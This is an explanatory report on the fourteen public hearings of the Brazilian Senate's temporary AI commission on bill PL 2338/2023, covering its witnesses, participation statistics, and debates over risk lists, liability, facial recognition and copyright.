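# The public hearings of Brazil's Senate AI commission, 2023–2024: who testified and what they argued

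## How the commission worked and whom it heard

The Temporary Internal Commission on Artificial Intelligence in Brazil (CTIA in Portuguese, hereafter "the commission") was a panel of Brazilian senators that worked on a general law for artificial intelligence in 2023 and 2024. The main proposal it considered was PL 2338/2023 ("the bill"), which Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, had introduced. The commission held fourteen public hearings between 17 October 2023 and 4 September 2024. The Senate's witness lists for those hearings name 94 people, including law professors, computer scientists, regulators, industry representatives, digital-rights researchers, an Indigenous leader and two famous singers.

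### The bill and where it came from

Before the Senate commission began its work, the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, had approved an AI bill by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, PL 21/2020, and sent it to the Senate. In 2022 Pacheco created a Commission of Jurists, a panel of legal experts, to examine that bill and two others by senators. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva chaired the panel's first meeting on 30 March 2022, according to Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022). Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was the panel's rapporteur, the member who writes a commission's report and proposes changes to a text. The jurists held hearings and an international seminar, and in December 2022 they delivered a draft law. Pacheco's 2023 bill is based on that draft.

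Mendes explained the bill's design to senators at the first hearing, in Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). One part sets out principles and individual rights. People would have the right to know that they are dealing with an AI system, understand the criteria behind a decision about them, contest decisions with significant legal effects and have a human take part. They would also have rights to privacy and freedom from discrimination.

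A second part of the bill sorts systems by risk. Mendes contrasted a spam filter with a facial-recognition system that can lead to someone's arrest, and argued that the same rules should not govern both. The bill prohibits excessive-risk systems and allows high-risk ones under stricter duties, such as an impact assessment. Article 17 lists the high-risk uses. The duties Mendes named include documentation, checks on accuracy and robustness, data management, and measures to make results explainable.

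The remaining part concerns supervision. A central authority would coordinate the law's application, while the existing regulators of each sector kept a role in their own fields. Mendes called this arrangement hybrid, and described the bill as a whole as a combination of two regulatory models, one based on rights and one on risk. (Under the first, what matters is that a decision affects a person. Under the second, the duties grow with the danger of the system.)

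The bill also contains rules on the civil liability of suppliers and operators for property or moral harm, whether individual or collective. They would have to report serious incidents and could draw up codes of good practice.

### Officers, work plan and calendar

The commission first met on 16 August 2023. The senators elected Carlos Viana of Minas Gerais president and Marcos Pontes of São Paulo, a former astronaut and science minister, vice-president (Senado Federal, *1ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, 2023). Eduardo Gomes of Tocantins became rapporteur under a prior agreement. The commission had up to 120 days to complete its work.

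Viana's opening speech focused on opaque and unpredictable systems and on racial discrimination in social programmes. Viana said public hearings were important because they let different parts of society join the debate, and invited the senators to a joint session the following week with Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice-president of Google. Viana called that session the first hearing, but the commission's numbered series does not include it.

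Four weeks later the emphasis had changed. In Senado Federal's *2ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), Viana told colleagues that the jurists' contribution must not override growth and new development, and that the law should not drive developers out of Brazil. Viana said the commission's job now was to hear the people close to the systems and projects. This was a fairly narrow view of who should be heard, though the rapporteur promised in the same meeting to hear as many people as possible from every sector.

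The work plan by Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, covered definitions, foreign models, prohibited practices, liability, bias, jobs, copyright and public services. Pontes asked for additions on technology development, strategic industries and cybersecurity. He also objected to an item that paired innovation with the precautionary principle, the idea that lawmakers should guard against a serious risk before they have proof of harm, and wanted it to cover innovation alone. He argued that Brazil might otherwise restrict something that another country allowed and end up importing it. Gomes accepted the suggestions and added the choice of regulator as a topic.

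The plan allowed about 90 days for hearings and written contributions, followed by 15 days for drafting. The commission instead held ten hearings over sixteen days in October and November 2023, none for the next eight months, three on consecutive days in July 2024, and a last one in September. The Senate publishes a result sheet for each meeting, and the first one for a hearing is Senado Federal's *Resultado da 5ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). The table draws on the fourteen hearing sheets and keeps the official meeting numbers.

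| Meeting | Date | Subject | Requested by | Some of the witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th | 17 Oct 2023 | Report of the Commission of Jurists | E. Gomes | Laura Schertel Mendes; Bruno Bioni (Data Privacy Brasil) |
| 6th | 18 Oct 2023 | Universities and research institutes | Pontes | Fábio Borges de Oliveira (national scientific computing laboratory) |
| 7th | 19 Oct 2023, morning | Legal and technical basics | E. Gomes | Lucas Borges de Carvalho (ANPD, the data protection authority); Nina da Hora (Instituto da Hora) |
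| 8th | 19 Oct 2023, afternoon | Health | Pontes | Edson Amaro Júnior (University of São Paulo) |
| 9th | 24 Oct 2023 | Models of regulation and enforcement | E. Gomes | Miriam Wimmer (ANPD); Loren Spíndola (Abes, software companies) |
| 10th | 25 Oct 2023 | Risks, innovation, education and jobs | E. Gomes | Time'i Awaete (Instituto Janeraka); Affonso Nina (Brasscom, technology companies) |
| 11th | 26 Oct 2023 | Risk, liability, rights and human oversight | E. Gomes | Cynthia Picolo (Lapin, a digital-policy institute); Estela Aranha (Ministry of Justice) |
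| 12th | 31 Oct 2023, morning | Elections and journalism | E. Gomes | Renata Mielli (Internet Steering Committee); Marcelo Rech (newspaper association) |
| 13th | 31 Oct 2023, afternoon | Cybercrime and criminal justice | E. Gomes | Tarcízio da Silva (Mozilla Foundation); Rony Vainzof (São Paulo industry federation) |
| 14th | 1 Nov 2023 | Industry, farming, finance, government, courts | Pontes | Luiz Fernando Bandeira de Mello (National Council of Justice) |
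| 17th | 1 July 2024 | Risk categories | Pontes | Jefferson Gomes (National Confederation of Industry); Rodrigo Scotti (Abria, an AI association) |
| 18th | 2 July 2024 | The bill in general | Pontes | Paula Guedes (Coalizão Direitos na Rede, digital-rights groups); Carlos Coninck Júnior (CUT, a trade-union federation) |
| 19th | 3 July 2024 | Governance and impact assessment | Pontes | Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat (singers); Ana Cecília Oliveira (Google Brasil) |
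| 22nd | 4 Sept 2024 | Self-regulation and good practice | Pontes | Ronaldo Lemos (ITS Rio, a technology institute); Courtney Lang (a Washington technology-industry council) |

Some of the commission's numbered meetings were not public hearings. The first two covered the election of officers and the work plan. Eduardo Gomes presented a preliminary text at the 15th meeting, on 24 April 2024, and accepted suggestions on it until 8 May. The Senate lists the 20th and 21st meetings, both in July 2024, as deliberative sessions, and the 23rd, on 28 November, as the reading of the rapporteur's report.

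On 11 June 2024 the full Senate held a debate on the bill that was much like a fifteenth hearing, though it was outside the commission's series. Eduardo Gomes and other senators had requested it, and Viana opened it from the chair. Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024) is the transcript. Seven of the fourteen invited speakers also appear on the commission's witness lists. The other seven included Marcos Barbosa Pinto of the Finance Ministry and Pablo Nunes, who coordinates a network that monitors public security. The table omits the debate because it was a sitting of the whole house, but a count of the people senators heard should include the other seven.

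### Inside a hearing, and in whose chair

Witnesses spoke for about ten minutes each, in the room or by video link, with time for discussion afterwards. Members of the public could send questions through the Senate's e-Cidadania website or by telephone, but witnesses did not have to answer them. Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) records that, after two witnesses had finished, Eduardo Gomes read out thirteen questions and comments together and invited the speakers to respond if they wished. Five were about the use of AI in courts. Others were about fake videos, liability and what guarantees workers would have if software replaced their jobs.

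The opening hearing was also unusual because all five witnesses had sat on the Commission of Jurists and were presenting their own draft.

Viana presided over the commission, but Eduardo Gomes and Pontes requested all fourteen hearings. Each requested seven, and Pontes's seven included all four held in 2024. They also chaired some of the sessions. Pontes opened the session of 17 October 2023 and handed over to Eduardo Gomes after the first witness because he had another appointment. Eduardo Gomes also opened the morning session of 19 October and, as Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023) shows, that of 26 October. Pontes opened the hearing of 25 October. On 1 July 2024 the person chairing described the request for that day's hearing as "my own", which identifies him as Pontes.

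Viana chaired the meetings on 2 and 3 July 2024, but mostly to manage the proceedings. In Senado Federal's *18ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Viana announced that the commission was entering its final phase and was open to all proposals and suggestions. The June plenary debate is a better source for the president's own views. Viana argued there that regulation should put the well-being of the people AI affects ahead of mere gains in productivity, and rejected hostility to technology as almost childish. Viana also told the Senate that the commission had heard "almost 70 specialists", which is consistent with the 69 appearances on the ten witness lists of 2023.

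The commission president's influence lay in the timetable. On 9 July 2024, Viana postponed a vote that was on the agenda, calling this "my decision, as president", as Congresso em Foco's *Presidente de comissão quer empurrar regulamentação de inteligência artificial* (2024) reported. Viana wanted to wait until after the municipal elections in October. The September hearing on self-regulation took place during the delay.

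### Who got a hearing

The fullest study of the sessions is Ana Luíza de Oliveira Gomes's master's dissertation at the University of Brasília, *A construção da governança algorítmica no Brasil* (2026). Gomes worked from the transcripts of all fourteen hearings and counted 104 participants, 89 of them outside guests. Women made up 26.9% of the participants. Only 4.8% represented what she calls non-hegemonic groups, meaning Indigenous people, Black people, workers and artists. She describes a "paradox of expertise" in which a technical and institutional elite dominated a forum that was supposed to be democratic. She judges that the process succeeded technically but fell short on democratic legitimacy.

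The Senate's lists give slightly different totals, with 101 appearances by 94 people. Juliano Maranhão, a law professor at the University of São Paulo, came three times and five others came twice. The gap between 89 and 94 is too small to matter for her argument. Her choice of base matters more, because her percentages correspond to 28 women and five representatives of marginalised groups out of 104, a total that includes fifteen people who were not outside guests, presumably mostly senators. Going by first names, about 31 of the 94 listed witnesses were women, or a third. Thirteen of the 31 spoke at just two hearings, on 26 October and the morning of 31 October, and the lists for the sessions on universities and on health include no women.

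The 4.8% figure depends heavily on who counts as a representative. Time'i Awaete, the union lawyer Carlos Coninck Júnior, Monte, Frejat, the dubbing actors' representative Fábio Azevedo and the children's authors' representative Andrea Viviana Taubman make six, not counting any witnesses who spoke for Black Brazilians. A looser definition might double the figure, but it would still be low. The dates arguably support her criticism better than the percentage does. Of those six, only Time'i Awaete appeared in 2023. The first trade unionist and the first artists appeared in July 2024, after the rapporteur had published a text.

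The mix of other witnesses also changed between the two rounds. By a rough count of the affiliations on the lists, companies and business associations supplied about nine of the 69 appearances in 2023 and about fifteen of the 32 in 2024. University academics made around a third of the appearances in 2023 and three in 2024. On 1 July 2024, when the hearing covered which systems the law should treat as dangerous, six of the seven witnesses had a business affiliation. Classifying borderline cases differently could shift these numbers by two or three but would not change the trend. Industry's presence was greatest when the senators were closest to voting, which was also when unions and artists first testified.

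Speaking time was only one form of access. The work plan also provided for written contributions and meetings with interested parties, which a count of witnesses leaves out. The count also doesn't measure influence, since eleven people spoke on 3 July and some were far better known than others.

Outsiders could learn the final line-up of some hearings only hours in advance. The first hearing was scheduled for 14:00 on 17 October 2023, and Senado Federal's *Pauta da 5ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023) shows a correction at 11:55 that day confirming a participant. For the hearing at 10:00 on 26 October, officials made the last changes at 18:08 the evening before, according to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 11ª Reunião da CTIA* (2023). These corrections do not show when witnesses received their invitations.

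The pace in 2024 was a more serious constraint. The commission approved Pontes's request for hearings on 18 June (Senado Federal, *Resultado da 16ª Reunião da CTIA*, 2024), then listed 27 witnesses for three days, from 1 to 3 July. On 4 July Viana, the commission's president, spoke of voting on the report the following Tuesday, which would have left the rapporteur six days after the last of those hearings to use the testimony. Viana had mentioned the previous day's nine specialists on 3 July and said that suggestions were still very welcome, and on 4 July he added that the text could change until the vote. Such an invitation favours organisations with staff who can draft an amendment over a weekend. The postponement of the vote on 9 July probably helped everyone else more than the invitation did.

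### What the word counts can show

The dissertation's other main result comes from a statistical analysis of vocabulary. Ana Luíza Gomes ran the transcripts, about 1.4 million characters, through the text-analysis program IRaMuTeQ. Its clustering procedure, the Reinert method, cuts the text into short passages, reduces words to their basic forms and records which words occur in which passages. It then splits the passages into two groups whose vocabularies differ as much as possible, and keeps dividing until it reaches a stable set of classes. The program lists the typical words of each class, and the researcher names the classes after reading the lists.

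She found five classes. The largest, which she named "global context and innovation", makes up 35.5% of the text, and "governance and risks" makes up 33.1%. The other three share the remaining 31.4%. She interprets the two largest classes as reflecting the hearings' central controversy, between protecting society from AI's risks and promoting the technology.

The 33.1% measures how much people talked about governance and risks, and cannot show how many of them favoured strict rules. Clustering groups passages by the words in them, and opponents in a debate about risk categories use the same words. A software lobbyist who wants fewer uses listed as high-risk and a digital-rights researcher who wants more would both be placed in "governance and risks". The agenda also affected the figure, because Eduardo Gomes and Pontes had set regulatory models, risk and governance as the subjects of at least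 four hearings, and witnesses mostly spoke about what the senators had asked them to discuss.

Her data include the share of each class in each of the fourteen meetings, so one could ask whether hearings that were heavy on risk were light on innovation. Here the arithmetic gets in the way. The five shares for any hearing add up to 100, and one class can grow only if others shrink. Suppose that passages fell into the classes purely at random, at the overall rates. The correlation between the two large classes across hearings would still be

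$$-\sqrt{\frac{0.331 \times 0.355}{0.669 \times 0.645}} \approx -0.52$$

With only fourteen hearings, chance variation would usually put the measured correlation anywhere between zero and about −0.8. Even a strongly negative correlation would therefore be weak evidence that the witnesses formed two opposing camps.

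## Risk categories, individual rights and liability: how strict should the law be?

In the transcripts, few of the bill's critics objected to stricter rules for more dangerous systems. They disagreed with its defenders about which systems count as dangerous, what rights the people affected should have and who should pay for mistakes. These questions overlapped because, under the original bill, whether a system was classified as high-risk also affected how easily a victim could win compensation.

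### Should the law list high-risk uses?

The jurists, with Mendes as their rapporteur, had listed high-risk uses in the bill, and digital-rights groups supported this approach. According to the Senado Federal's transcript of the hearing on 26 October 2023, Fernanda Rodrigues of Iris, an internet research institute, argued that principles alone could not deal with the harm AI was already doing. She wanted impact assessments and audits before a system reached the market and monitoring afterwards, and warned against letting companies treat these as a checklist. Cynthia Picolo of Lapin agreed that principles were not enough. She also wanted developers to disclose their energy use, their equipment and where they host data, and she wanted a regulator able to limit the consumption of natural resources. Picolo responded to the complaint that the bill ignored opportunity by saying that promoting opportunity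 was a job for public policy, and that the bill did provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision.

The business associations criticized the list somewhat indirectly. Affonso Nina of Brasscom did not discuss it in Senado Federal's transcript of 25 October 2023, but he called the concern with risk exaggerated and warned that the law could become a handbrake on the country. He wanted existing agencies to regulate applications of AI. For example, the health regulator Anvisa could deal with a company that used AI to develop a medicine.

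Carlos Affonso de Souza, who spoke for Abranet, an internet industry association, objected that the bill recognised only two kinds of responsible party, suppliers and operators. He wanted more thought about the role of companies that build general models, such as GPT or Llama, which many others then adapt for their own products. Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute for competition and consumer law, said that rules based on risk made sense for a law covering so many sectors, but her main complaint was about individual rights.

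Academics and a smaller AI association made the more specific criticisms. Adriana Rollo of I2AI said on 26 October that the high-risk list covered whole sectors, including health, education and the courts. She described a Brazilian startup whose system reads medical reports to shorten the wait between a breast-cancer diagnosis and treatment. The system makes no diagnosis, and she put its risk at zero. That estimate is too low, since Rollo also cited research linking treatment delays to higher mortality, and a system that overlooked a report could cause such a delay. Her better example was a robot that drives through fields looking for pests, which might count as an autonomous vehicle and therefore as high-risk.

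Luciano Vieira de Araújo of the University of São Paulo gave a similar example from his own work. His group helped run a free online course on public procurement law, which had enrolled more than 25,000 people from 51% of Brazil's municipalities. The group planned to use AI to help students who started at different levels. He expected the course to count as high-risk because the bill listed education, and perhaps to face strict liability. He thought the volunteer teachers would rather give up.

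Ana Carla Bliacheriene, a law professor at the same university, argued that risk depends on the activity, not the area in which it takes place. She said the drafters had skipped normal steps of risk analysis, such as collecting data and measuring the risks they had identified, and had written a law based on fear and punishment. She wanted the courts off the list and defended robot judges for some very specific cases. The federal judge Caroline Tauk had said the day before that Brazilian courts already used 64 AI systems, mostly to sort and group cases, and that none was known to discriminate. But Tauk also said the systems lacked transparency, which makes the absence of known discrimination less reassuring.

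Leonardo Parentoni of the Federal University of Minas Gerais proposed a different test, under which the law would be stricter the more a system replaces human decisions. He argued that a surgical robot needs a great deal of regulation, while a phone assistant that recommends a restaurant needs little, even if the restaurant has paid for the recommendation, because the user still chooses. Parentoni also rejected a general requirement that AI outperform people. A bomb-disposal robot with a success rate of 50% or 60% may be preferable to a human expert with a rate of 90%, because when the robot fails, no one is killed.

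This test would probably fit the crop robot and the online course better than a list of sectors. Its weak point is that it assumes a person who receives a recommendation really makes the decision. Senator Pontes had unintentionally given a counterexample on 25 October, when he described drivers who follow their GPS without thinking and end up in the wrong place. Estela Aranha of the Ministry of Justice gave another reason for caution, saying that even in the United States, which she considered more liberal about regulation, the authorities ask the makers of medical AI about their data, bias, clinical testing and human supervision.

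### What the rules would cost a startup

Small companies argued their case in July 2024, when senators had a new text, dated 18 June. Its Article 12 required a preliminary assessment to establish a system's level of risk. In Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Mateus Costa-Ribeiro, founder of the startup Talisman IA, complained that even a model for telling cats from dogs would need this assessment. He said engineers would have to spend at least 30% of their time explaining their work, and he likened the duties on high-risk models to prior censorship. He also pointed to fines of R$50 million or 2% of revenue, whichever was greater, and said his main American competitor could sell to Brazilian clients without facing the same regulation.

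Rodrigo Scotti of Abria, whose community includes more than 650 companies, cited the technology institute ITS Rio, which had counted 39 obligations in the European Union's AI law and at least 69 in the Brazilian text. Scotti feared that only large companies would have the time and money to comply.

Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede answered the next day, according to the Senado Federal's transcript of 2 July. She said the preliminary assessment only establishes which duties apply and does not stop anyone from developing a system. She pointed to the bill's section on incentives for startups and small firms, and cited a European Commission study estimating that only 5% to 15% of systems would be high-risk. According to Guedes, the study put the extra cost for those systems at close to zero in sectors that already had similar obligations and at 5% to 10% elsewhere.

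Neither set of numbers settles the matter. The count of obligations includes duties that many startups would never face, and it doesn't measure how much work each one involves. The European estimates depend on the European list of high-risk systems, and an average across all systems understates what a company whose only product is high-risk would face. Costa-Ribeiro's 30% would be the most useful figure if he had given a calculation to support it. Guedes was right that an assessment is not censorship. It could still be a serious burden for a harmless product if it took a month rather than an hour, but neither of them said how long it would take.

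The other industry argument, which Pontes made repeatedly, was that a list in a statute would soon be out of date. He said that a high-risk use today could be low-risk tomorrow, and vice versa, and that Congress could not amend the law every year. He wanted broad principles in the law and a council to update the risk tables. Guedes replied that the June text already provided a way to update its list.

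But companies also worried about a list that could be updated. At the hearing on 1 July the lawyer Patricia Peck warned that a regulator could reclassify a system after a firm had invested for the long term, possibly even into the prohibited category. Costa-Ribeiro objected that the criteria in Article 15 would let the authorities label almost any widely used model high-risk. So industry witnesses complained both that the categories were too rigid and that they could change. These are real drawbacks of opposite choices, and Pontes's council would still have the second, because the tables would be easier to change than a list in the law.

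At least one sceptic, Rodrigo Badaró, became more supportive. In October 2023 Badaró, then a member of the national council that oversees prosecutors, asked whether it might be better to widen the debate and wait for damage to occur. In July 2024, speaking for the Brazilian bar association, he said the text had improved greatly and that, some adjustments aside, it would help development. He now worried more about courts, agencies, states and cities all writing their own rules.

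Guedes supported the June text but thought its high-risk list was too short. She wanted credit scoring restored to it because access to credit affects so many other rights and automated scoring can discriminate. In October 2023 Rodrigues had recommended a coalition technical note that went further, listing credit scoring with autonomous weapons and emotion recognition as systems that should be banned. By July 2024 the campaigners had won a ban on autonomous weapons and were trying to get credit scoring classed as high-risk again.

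### Which rights, and for whom?

Mattiuzzo objected that the bill increased companies' duties with risk but gave people the same rights whatever the system's risk level, with no guidance on adapting them. She accepted the reason for having such rights. AI systems find patterns, and some patterns are coincidences. Her example was a well-known chart in which drownings in swimming pools rise and fall with the number of films starring Nicolas Cage. A system that relied on a correlation like that could exclude people for no good reason, possibly without anyone noticing, because the excluded group would not match any familiar category such as race.

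Aranha defended general rights. She said the European AI law can leave them out because Europe's data protection law already provides several, including human review of decisions, while Brazil lacked some of that protection and had to create it. What these rights required in practice would vary with the effect on the person. If an algorithm sets a worker's pay, for instance, the worker must be able to find out how much a job will pay. She also emphasised a right to reasonable inference, which would protect people from decisions based on unsuitable data or unreliable statistical methods.

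Her answer explains why the rights exist but does not resolve much of Mattiuzzo's complaint. If the weight of a right depends on the system's effect, companies need to know how, and they cannot learn that from the general principle.

Souza disliked the bill's term for the holder of these rights, a "person affected" by AI. He thought it implied that contact with AI was exceptional, when it would soon be routine for everyone, and he preferred a neutral term like "data subject" in the data protection law. The change would be small, but it fits Aranha's view that the rights belong to everybody.

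Tauk, the judge, pointed out that the right to an explanation can conflict with trade secrecy, because companies can legally protect source code, algorithms and databases. She proposed giving people the minimum information they need to go to court. A company could refuse to reveal more only if it proved that it had actually kept the rest secret. Scotti feared that explanations would help fraudsters get around fraud-detection systems.

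Demi Getschko, the engineer who heads the organisation that runs Brazil's internet domain, doubted that an AI system's decisions could always be fully explained. A program that learns chess may beat a grandmaster, but reading its code will not show why it won. Getschko favoured using such systems to assist people and was wary of letting them make critical decisions alone.

### Facial recognition and the police

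Facial recognition produced the clearest demand for a ban. Rodrigues argued on 26 October that some technologies do more harm than good in Brazil, including facial recognition in public spaces and predictive policing. She said that more than half of Brazilians describe themselves as Black or brown and that racism is built into the criminal justice system. Mattiuzzo said one technical cause of error was that developers had trained many systems mainly on pictures of white Western men. These systems then failed to recognise Black people or mistook them for someone else.

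Mendes had told senators that 90% of the people arrested through facial recognition were Black. The figure comes from a survey by Pablo Nunes, whose monitoring network recorded 151 arrests in 2019. It covers only the arrests for which the network could establish the person's race, so the sample is small as well as early. It also doesn't measure how often the cameras were wrong. Separating the effect of the technology from that of ordinary policing would require data on the racial make-up of the places with cameras and of the people police arrest there without using the cameras. Still, the campaigners' argument does not depend on a high error rate, because if policing is already discriminatory, even an accurate system can help the police discriminate more.

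The June 2024 text prohibited real-time remote biometric identification in places open to the public, with exceptions. Guedes asked the senators to remove the exceptions for public security and criminal justice. She said the technology discriminated against Black people and residents of poor districts, and wasted public money because it did not work well.

Peck, by contrast, wanted to loosen the same clause. The exceptions were mostly for public security, and she thought they left unclear how the clause applied to private users. Shopping centres, banks, sports arenas and schools already used cameras with facial recognition, and schools had invested heavily in security since the previous year. She suggested either taking specific technologies out of the law or adding exceptions for private security and the protection of vulnerable people. The second option would remove most of the prohibition,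 because it would permit facial recognition in many of the public places where people spend their time.

At the hearing on 25 October 2023, Time'i Awaete, whose people live near Altamira in the Amazon, raised the broader fear that AI could become another tool for monitoring and colonising them. He asked what security his community would have against being watched. Senator Pontes replied by praising an Amazon reserve where cameras, microphones and AI detect people who should not be there. He meant this as an example of environmental protection, but it did not address the question.

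### Who pays when a system causes harm?

Under the original bill, the supplier or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system would face strict liability. For other systems, the law would presume that the supplier or operator was at fault unless it proved otherwise.

Suppose a bank's scoring system confuses two customers and refuses one of them a loan. If credit scoring were on the high-risk list, the customer would have to prove the mistake and the resulting loss, but not that the bank had been careless. If it were not on the list, the bank could escape liability by proving that it had taken proper care. Under an ordinary fault rule, the customer would have to prove carelessness, usually without access to the system.

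On 26 October, Rollo made the fullest attack on these rules. She argued that the high-risk list was so long that strict liability would cover many startups. She said Brazilian law already offered remedies, including strict liability in consumer cases under the consumer code. She saw no reason to extend similar protection to contracts between companies, because companies can negotiate their own terms and the AI supplier is often the weaker side. She also objected that developers could remain liable for a system when they were no longer involved in distributing or using it. She said nobody holds the knife manufacturer Tramontina responsible for a stabbing. Parentoni took up the comparison to argue against liability for software that only suggests a reading of a medical scan to a doctor.

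Costa-Ribeiro made the same case against new rules in July 2024. He said the Civil Code already requires a company to repair the damage its product causes, and that under the consumer code the company may also bear the burden of proof.

The knife comparison fits misuse but not the loan, where nobody has used the system for a crime and the product itself has gone wrong. The argument from existing law is better. By that argument, the bank's customer, as a consumer, might gain little from the bill. People who have no consumer relationship with the company would gain the most, such as a job applicant whom a recruitment system rejects by mistake. Rollo's example of two companies with lawyers on both sides does not cover them.

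Although liability was on the agenda for 26 October, no witness that day defended strict liability in detail. Rodrigues called for firm rights and responsibilities, and Aranha said that responsibility should match the level of impact. The best support came indirectly from the previous day's technical and legal testimony. If a learning system's decision can be impossible to explain, as Getschko said, and trade secrets protect what can be explained, as Tauk said, then a victim will often be unable to prove fault. That is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company, but it does not by itself justify strict liability, because presumed fault would solve much of the same problem.

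### The view from computing

Wagner Meira Júnior, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, told the hearing on 2 July 2024 that the text had improved greatly since October 2023. He thanked the rapporteur on behalf of academia for distinguishing research and development from commercial operation. With that distinction, university experiments need not carry the same duties as products on sale. He also welcomed a committee of AI specialists and scientists to follow the technology, and the addition of transparent governance.

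Meira also doubted whether anyone could carry out the rules. Article 32 referred to a guarantee of up to ten years, but some systems have a new version every day, and he asked which version the guarantee would cover. Many systems also depend on foreign technology such as ChatGPT, and he could not see how the law would deal with those parts. Terms such as fairness and adequate information are subjective, and an explanation that satisfies one user may mean nothing to another. Some goals also conflicted, since explaining a system can expose private data or intellectual property. Because systems and users constantly change, he feared that monitoring a system could cost more than running it.

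Araújo had raised a related problem with human supervision in October. The bill excused companies from human review only where it was provably impossible. He said that, to an engineer, review may be possible but still make no sense because of the time and cost. He added that people get tired and have their own biases, so a human reviewer may create a false sense of security. Bliacheriene likewise thought the bill overvalued human supervision in tasks that AI could do better and more cheaply.

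These objections differ from the startups' complaint about the number of duties, because an exemption for small firms would not fix a guarantee that refers to no particular version or help a reviewer who cannot find the errors. Peck, a lawyer, made one of the more practical suggestions for stricter rules. She wanted minimum security requirements built into products from the start, including protection against data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a system learns from. She thought the June text had too much detail about particular technologies and too little about such security requirements.

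## Copyright, journalism, elections and jobs: who would bear the costs?

The startups and trade associations had told senators what regulation would cost them. Musicians, writers, journalists and a trade-union lawyer described the harm AI was doing, or might soon do, to people like them. The artists and the union lawyer wanted the Senate to pass the bill soon, while several of the experts on news and elections advised taking more time.

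### Creators ask for consent and payment

The singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat, the dubbing actors' representative Fábio Azevedo and the children's author Andrea Viviana Taubman spoke on 3 July 2024. The official subject that day was governance and impact assessment, but Senado Federal's *19ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024) shows that they talked mostly about copyright. They were concerned about text and data mining, in which software copies and analyses huge collections of text, images or sound to find patterns. Developers train generative AI this way.

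By then the rapporteur's text had a copyright chapter, Articles 60 to 65. Artur Romeu of Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, had summarised it the day before, according to the Senado Federal transcript of 2 July. Developers would have to disclose the datasets they used for training. Copyright owners could allow or refuse the use of their works and negotiate payment individually or as a group.

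Monte spoke in general terms for the whole cultural sector, from illustrators and actors to journalists. Her detailed proposals on transparency, responsibility, payment and sectoral regulation were in a document she promised to send to the rapporteur's office as soon as she had finished. In *Carta ao Congresso brasileiro*, she cited the support of over 40 professional associations and a public letter to senators with more than 1,000 signatories, including Caetano Veloso and Fernanda Montenegro.

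Frejat agreed with Monte and was more specific. He wanted developers to tell authors about mining, get their permission and pay them. He said developers had already processed much of Brazil's cultural heritage without asking, so they should also account for what they had taken. He thought a two-year tolerance period for experiments was far too long for generative AI, and he wanted penalties to apply during it. He put most emphasis on the regulator. The Ministry of Culture has staff who understand copyright, and he wanted it to have the final say instead of a council whose members mostly knew nothing about the subject.

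Taubman pointed out that the Constitution gives authors the exclusive right to use, publish and reproduce their works. She asked for compulsory payment, including for AI training, and penalties for developers who did not pay. Someone had told the commission that creative works were like a petrol station for AI systems, and Taubman asked who would fill up without the owner's consent and leave without paying.

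Azevedo had already tried contracts as an alternative to a law, and he concluded that self-regulation was impossible. Dubbing actors in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro had organised after realising that their recordings could feed generative AI. Most of the large distributors agreed to contract clauses promising transparency and compensation if the actors' voices went into such systems. But other companies would not negotiate, and online firms were cloning voices and selling them despite Brazil's copyright and data protection laws. Azevedo's experience suggests the narrower conclusion that contracts can restrain distributors that need actors, but not cloning sites that need only their old recordings.

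He also wanted the law to class generative systems for cultural production as risky, to protect jobs and the accents and rhythms of Brazilian Portuguese. He expected children learning to read and people with disabilities to notice the effects of machine dubbing first. The proposed classification went much further than control over a voice, and might have covered a small studio that used AI to draft a storyboard.

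Time'i Awaete's fear of surveillance, which he had described in October 2023, raised a different question of consent. His community would need a way to refuse the monitoring, which the copyright chapter did not offer and a share of the profits would not provide. In July 2024 Paula Guedes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede listed the loss of indigenous languages and cultures among AI's risks.

### Google and the case for data mining

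Ana Cecília Oliveira, who handles government relations for Google Brasil, spoke at the same hearing as the artists. She said the text had improved greatly, and that AI was too important not to regulate, and not to regulate well. Much of her speech was about uses that people hardly notice, such as search suggestions, maps and spam filters. She said Gmail blocked about 10 million emails a minute and stopped 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. She also mentioned cancer research, new medicines and flood forecasting.

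Oliveira asked for a decentralised system of governance led by each sector's regulators, because banks, drug companies and transport have different problems. She wanted self-regulation to play a strategic part and did not want a single central approach to general-purpose AI.

Second, she asked for a narrower definition of high risk, with clear criteria based on evidence. She thought the existing one would impose unnecessary costs on researchers and on companies of every size. She was particularly concerned about systems that recommend or moderate content. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and machine learning had helped the company remove more than 20 million unsuitable videos in 2023. These figures show that YouTube needs automation, but not that a duty to assess its systems would stop them from working. Oliveira also complained that the text departed from Brazil's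 internet law on harm from content that users post, and suggested combining the general civil and consumer codes with rules for such cases.

On copyright, Oliveira argued that AI learns from varied information much as people do. She said extra obligations would make training more expensive and could prevent developers from updating their models with material that reflected Brazilian culture. She recommended the more permissive approaches of Singapore and Japan.

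Igor Luna, a consultant for the digital-business association camara-e.net, said the June text would require a developer to know who owned each of trillions of items, disclose which ones its software had used and pay for them. Sometimes the software used only a few seconds of a work, he said, and nobody had set a price for that. He also said that Brazilian law already lets people use the ideas in a work and reproduce short extracts, and that the software processes works to understand language, not to copy them. He argued that because developers could not predict the cost, they would avoid anything that might be protected by copyright, and artists would get no money.

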